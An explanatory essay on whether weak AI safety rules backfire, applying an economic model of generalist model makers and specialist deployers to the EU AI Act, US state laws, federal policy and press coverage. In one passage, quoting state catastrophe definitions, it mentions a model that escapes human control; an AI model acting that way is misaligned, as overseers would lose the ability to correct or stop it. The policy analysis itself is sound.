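The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams, rates borrowers or assists in surgery. The company that builds such a system, usually the specialist in the model's terms, has most of the duties. Most of these are procedures, such as managing risks and keeping records. But Article 15 also sets a safety level, though not a numerical one, by requiring an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

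Technical standards could set numerical requirements. European standards bodies missed deadlines for them in April and August 2025, and published the first in October 2026. It covers quality management, so it also sets a procedure. The remaining standards matter more to whether the rules backfire, because the Act presumes that a company that meets a published standard complies with the corresponding duty. The specialist may therefore stop improving safety once it meets the standard. If the standards bodies set required test scores at or slightly below what current products achieve, the law would closely resemble the dangerous case.

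The high-risk rules do not apply yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act to postpone them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. For at least sixteen months, the EU will enforce duties on generalists without the high-risk duties on specialists, a sequence that cannot backfire in the model. Any free riding could still begin before December 2027, because a generalist that trains a model in early 2027 already knows that some of its customers will soon have to meet a standard.

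Article 25 of the Act is a partial safeguard. It requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical help the suppliers will provide. This could stop a generalist from leaving its customers without the help they need to comply, but it doesn't prevent the generalist from delivering a less safe model with good documentation.

Colorado's AI Act covers "developers" and "deployers", both of which are usually downstream of the company that trained the base model. The developer is typically the company that built a hiring or lending tool, and the deployer is the employer or bank that uses it. The text the governor signed in 2024 requires both to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Lawmakers later postponed the law's start to June 2026 while they reconsidered it, so this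 classification covers only the 2024 text.

A "reasonable care" standard also doesn't closely match the model's fixed minimum. A generalist can rely on a fixed minimum because it knows in advance exactly what the specialist will deliver. It would have more trouble predicting what a court will consider reasonable, especially if that depends on what other companies were doing at the time.

Two other laws bind only companies downstream. California's Senate Bill 243, in effect since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Neither law sets a pass mark, so an employer could publish a bad audit result and keep using the tool without breaking Local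 Law 144, although other anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

The chatbot law is the closer match because it is meant to keep dangerous content from reaching users. If operators had to prove that their filters worked to a given standard, a generalist could do less to train such content out of its model. But the law only requires operators to maintain a protocol, so the generalist can't be sure that they would make up for its reduced effort.

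An older rule for medical devices, which Congress did not write for AI, may fit better than any of these. Many devices reach the American market after their maker shows that they are at least as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale. The rule sets an actual safety level, applies it to the company that sells the product, and bases it on past products. As tools improve, a standard tied to an older device can fall below what companies would now achieve without it. Whether the rule then backfires depends on how strictly regulators apply the comparison and whether the device contains another company's general-purpose model.

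| Law | Position in December 2026 | Whom it mainly binds | What it requires | Resemblance to the dangerous case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Generalists | Documentation; for the largest models, evaluation and risk reduction | None on its own |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Starts December 2027 and August 2028 | Specialists | Mostly procedures, plus "appropriate" levels | Possible once standards contain numbers |
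| California SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | Generalists | Safety disclosures and incident reports | None on its own |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted in December 2025 | Generalists | Safety framework and incident reports | None on its own |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027; framework and audits 2028 | Generalists | Self-written framework and yearly audit | None on its own |
| Colorado AI Act (2024 text) | Start postponed to June 2026 for revision | Makers and users of decision tools | Reasonable care | Partial: right companies, no fixed level |
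| California SB 243 | In effect since January 2026 | Chatbot operators | Safety protocol | Partial: right companies, no fixed level |
| New York City Local Law 144 | City has enforced it since July 2023 | Employers | Bias audit and publication | Slight: no pass mark |

### When the two layers cover different harms

California now binds both the makers of frontier models and the operators of chatbots, but this does not solve the problem because the two laws address different harms. The state frontier laws concern catastrophes, which the Illinois text defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property, through a weapon, a crime or cyberattack by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes human control. CSIS reports the same casualty and damage thresholds for California and New York.

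A chatbot that encourages one teenager to self-harm falls far below that threshold. For this kind of safety, the generalist's floor in California is zero, just as it would be if the state had passed only the chatbot law. The model uses a single number for safety, so its two floors always apply to the same thing. In actual legislation, the two floors often apply to different kinds of safety, so the number of industry layers a government regulates is a poor test of whether it has guarded against backfiring.

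European law overlaps more. Its definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to one person and violations of fundamental rights, and the code of practice covers some risks to society as well as catastrophes. A generalist whose model repeatedly caused harm in hiring tools might therefore have to report it. But the duties on model makers don't limit how biased a model may be when a specialist receives it, so a generalist could leave the work of reducing bias to its customers.

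### Washington and the states

The federal government has mostly opposed state AI laws. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on them and dropped it. According to CSIS, an executive order in December 2025 then created a task force to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House proposed a light federal framework that would override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the states' rules stand unless Congress or a court removes them.

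Federal officials have nevertheless intervened directly with model makers. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to new models before release. In the same month, officials used export controls to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. By August, according to ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, the administration was regularly preventing releases based on criteria it had not specified. These measures all apply to generalists. A generalist cannot free ride on a rule that binds only itself, though it may struggle to comply with an unwritten rule.

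One of the bills before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that large developers would need an outside certificate that they follow their own framework. For very large developers, a licensed organisation would judge whether their safety practices are adequate. That judgement would be closer to a floor on the generalist than anything in the three state laws.

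OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the approach of California, New York and Illinois in federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The AI Now Institute's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* warned in 2025 that a federal law that required basic disclosures and blocked stricter state rules could be as harmful as no regulation, because it would legitimise business as usual. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would let states keep full authority until Congress has put a strong framework into effect. After that, states would lose authority only over national security risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

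In the model, the effect of a federal override depends on which state laws it removes. If Congress blocked state rules on model makers but left the rules on uses alone, only specialists would have duties, and any weak minimum standard among those rules could make products less safe. If Congress instead blocked the rules on uses and kept disclosure duties for model makers, it would remove that danger, along with any benefit from the rules on uses. ARI's division would leave specialists under state law for everyday harms and generalists under federal law for catastrophes, the same mismatch that California already has.

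### How the press reported the finding

Yildirim's Gizmodo headline, "Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim", omits the condition that the rule falls wholly or mainly on specialists. A reader who saw only the headline might conclude that the Illinois law is worse than no law. But that law binds the companies on which a floor never backfires in the model. The article itself includes much of the missing condition, because it contrasts model developers with the companies that apply their technology. Three days later, PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* opened with the same unconditional claim and made the distinction further down. The "can" in its headline is more accurate than Gizmodo's "is", since most weak floors in the main simulation do no harm.

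Both articles also make the result sound like observed behavior, although so far it appears only in the model's equations. Yildirim writes that developers "tend to cut corners" when the government regulates only their customers, and both articles quote Laufer's remark that "there's a free-riding behavior that occurs".

In the model's prisoner's dilemma, the companies invest too little because each keeps only part of the revenue from its own work. They are not uncertain about each other's choices. Yildirim makes a less obvious mistake by explaining the dilemma through players who do not know what the other will choose, and PYMNTS adds that strong regulation reduces this uncertainty.

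PYMNTS also says that federal policy focuses on model developers and state policy on uses. But by the time the article was published, three states had enacted laws on frontier developers, while the main federal scheme for testing their models was voluntary.

### Regulate uses, models or both?

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* argues that general-purpose AI is so adaptable that the technology itself is a poor target for rules. This is a good argument for regulating uses instead, and the model does not contradict it. But the model suggests that a rule on uses should demand clearly more than current products achieve, require specific work from the specialist, or come with a duty on the generalist that covers the same harm.

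The model also gives some support to critics of rules on uses. In a commentary on Colorado's law, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that small companies can't absorb the costs of testing, audits and lawyers as large ones can. In the safety-only example, a floor of 0.4 cuts the specialist's profit by nearly 80 per cent, and none of that loss comes from paperwork. The institute also objects that heavy rules on AI may preserve flawed human decisions. The model can't test this objection because it doesn't include what people would use instead of the product.

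Arguments for regulating models have shifted toward transparency. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's study of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. It also credits the laws with holding developers to their safety commitments. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes disclosure as groundwork for later policy.

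A law that only makes developers continue what they already do can be useful in the model, even though it changes nothing on the day it takes effect. In the safety-only example, the harmful band disappears once the generalist's floor reaches 0.25, its voluntary level. Holding developers to their present practice would therefore be enough to make a later rule on specialists safe. The existing state laws fall short of this because developers can rewrite their frameworks and the frameworks cover only catastrophic risks.

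*What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) favours managing risks from both the development and the application of AI. This is closest to Laufer's own position, and the model supports it provided that both sets of duties address the same harm and the generalist's duties are more than token. Under the model, a legislature that can't meet these conditions would do better to regulate the generalist first.

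### Weak laws as a step to stronger ones

Michael Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, supports weak laws for a different reason. Dickens wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, and does not expect weak laws alone to prevent a catastrophe. They would mainly help prepare for stronger ones. Safety tests and whistleblower protections could expose alarming behaviour, regulators would learn through monitoring who can build advanced systems, and passing a first law might make politicians more willing to pass a second.

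Dickens acknowledges that the evidence for that last step is thin. The most rigorous relevant research he found was a 1983 review of studies on whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The results were mixed, and some showed the opposite effect. Weak laws might also produce fatigue, leading politicians to ask why they need more rules when they already have some. Requiring companies to follow their published safety frameworks might lead them to publish frameworks that demand little of them.

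The backfiring result has little bearing on this argument, because "weak" has two meanings here. Dickens means light rules, and most of his examples are reporting, testing and security duties for the companies that build the models. Laufer and colleagues mean a safety floor at or below the level the market would have reached anyway. Citing the paper against the Illinois law or Dickens's list confuses the two meanings.

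The result does matter for a politician who accepts a low floor on specialists in the hope of raising it later. Suppose a strong floor of 0.6 would arrive in ten years without the weak law. A weak floor of 0.4 lowers safety by 0.1 for as long as it lasts, while the strong floor raises it by 0.1. If each year counts equally, the weak law has to bring the strong one forward by at least five years to make up for the harm. If the weak law leads instead to floors of 0.5 on the generalist and 1 on the product, safety rises to 1, and bringing those floors forward by 20 months is enough.

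The weak floor would also change who wants the next law. The specialist earns 0.04 under a floor of 0.4 and would earn 0.25 under the pair of floors, so it has far more reason to campaign for duties on its supplier than it had before any law existed. The generalist would also gain, from 0.2 to 0.25, though it would gain more from a stricter rule on the specialist alone.
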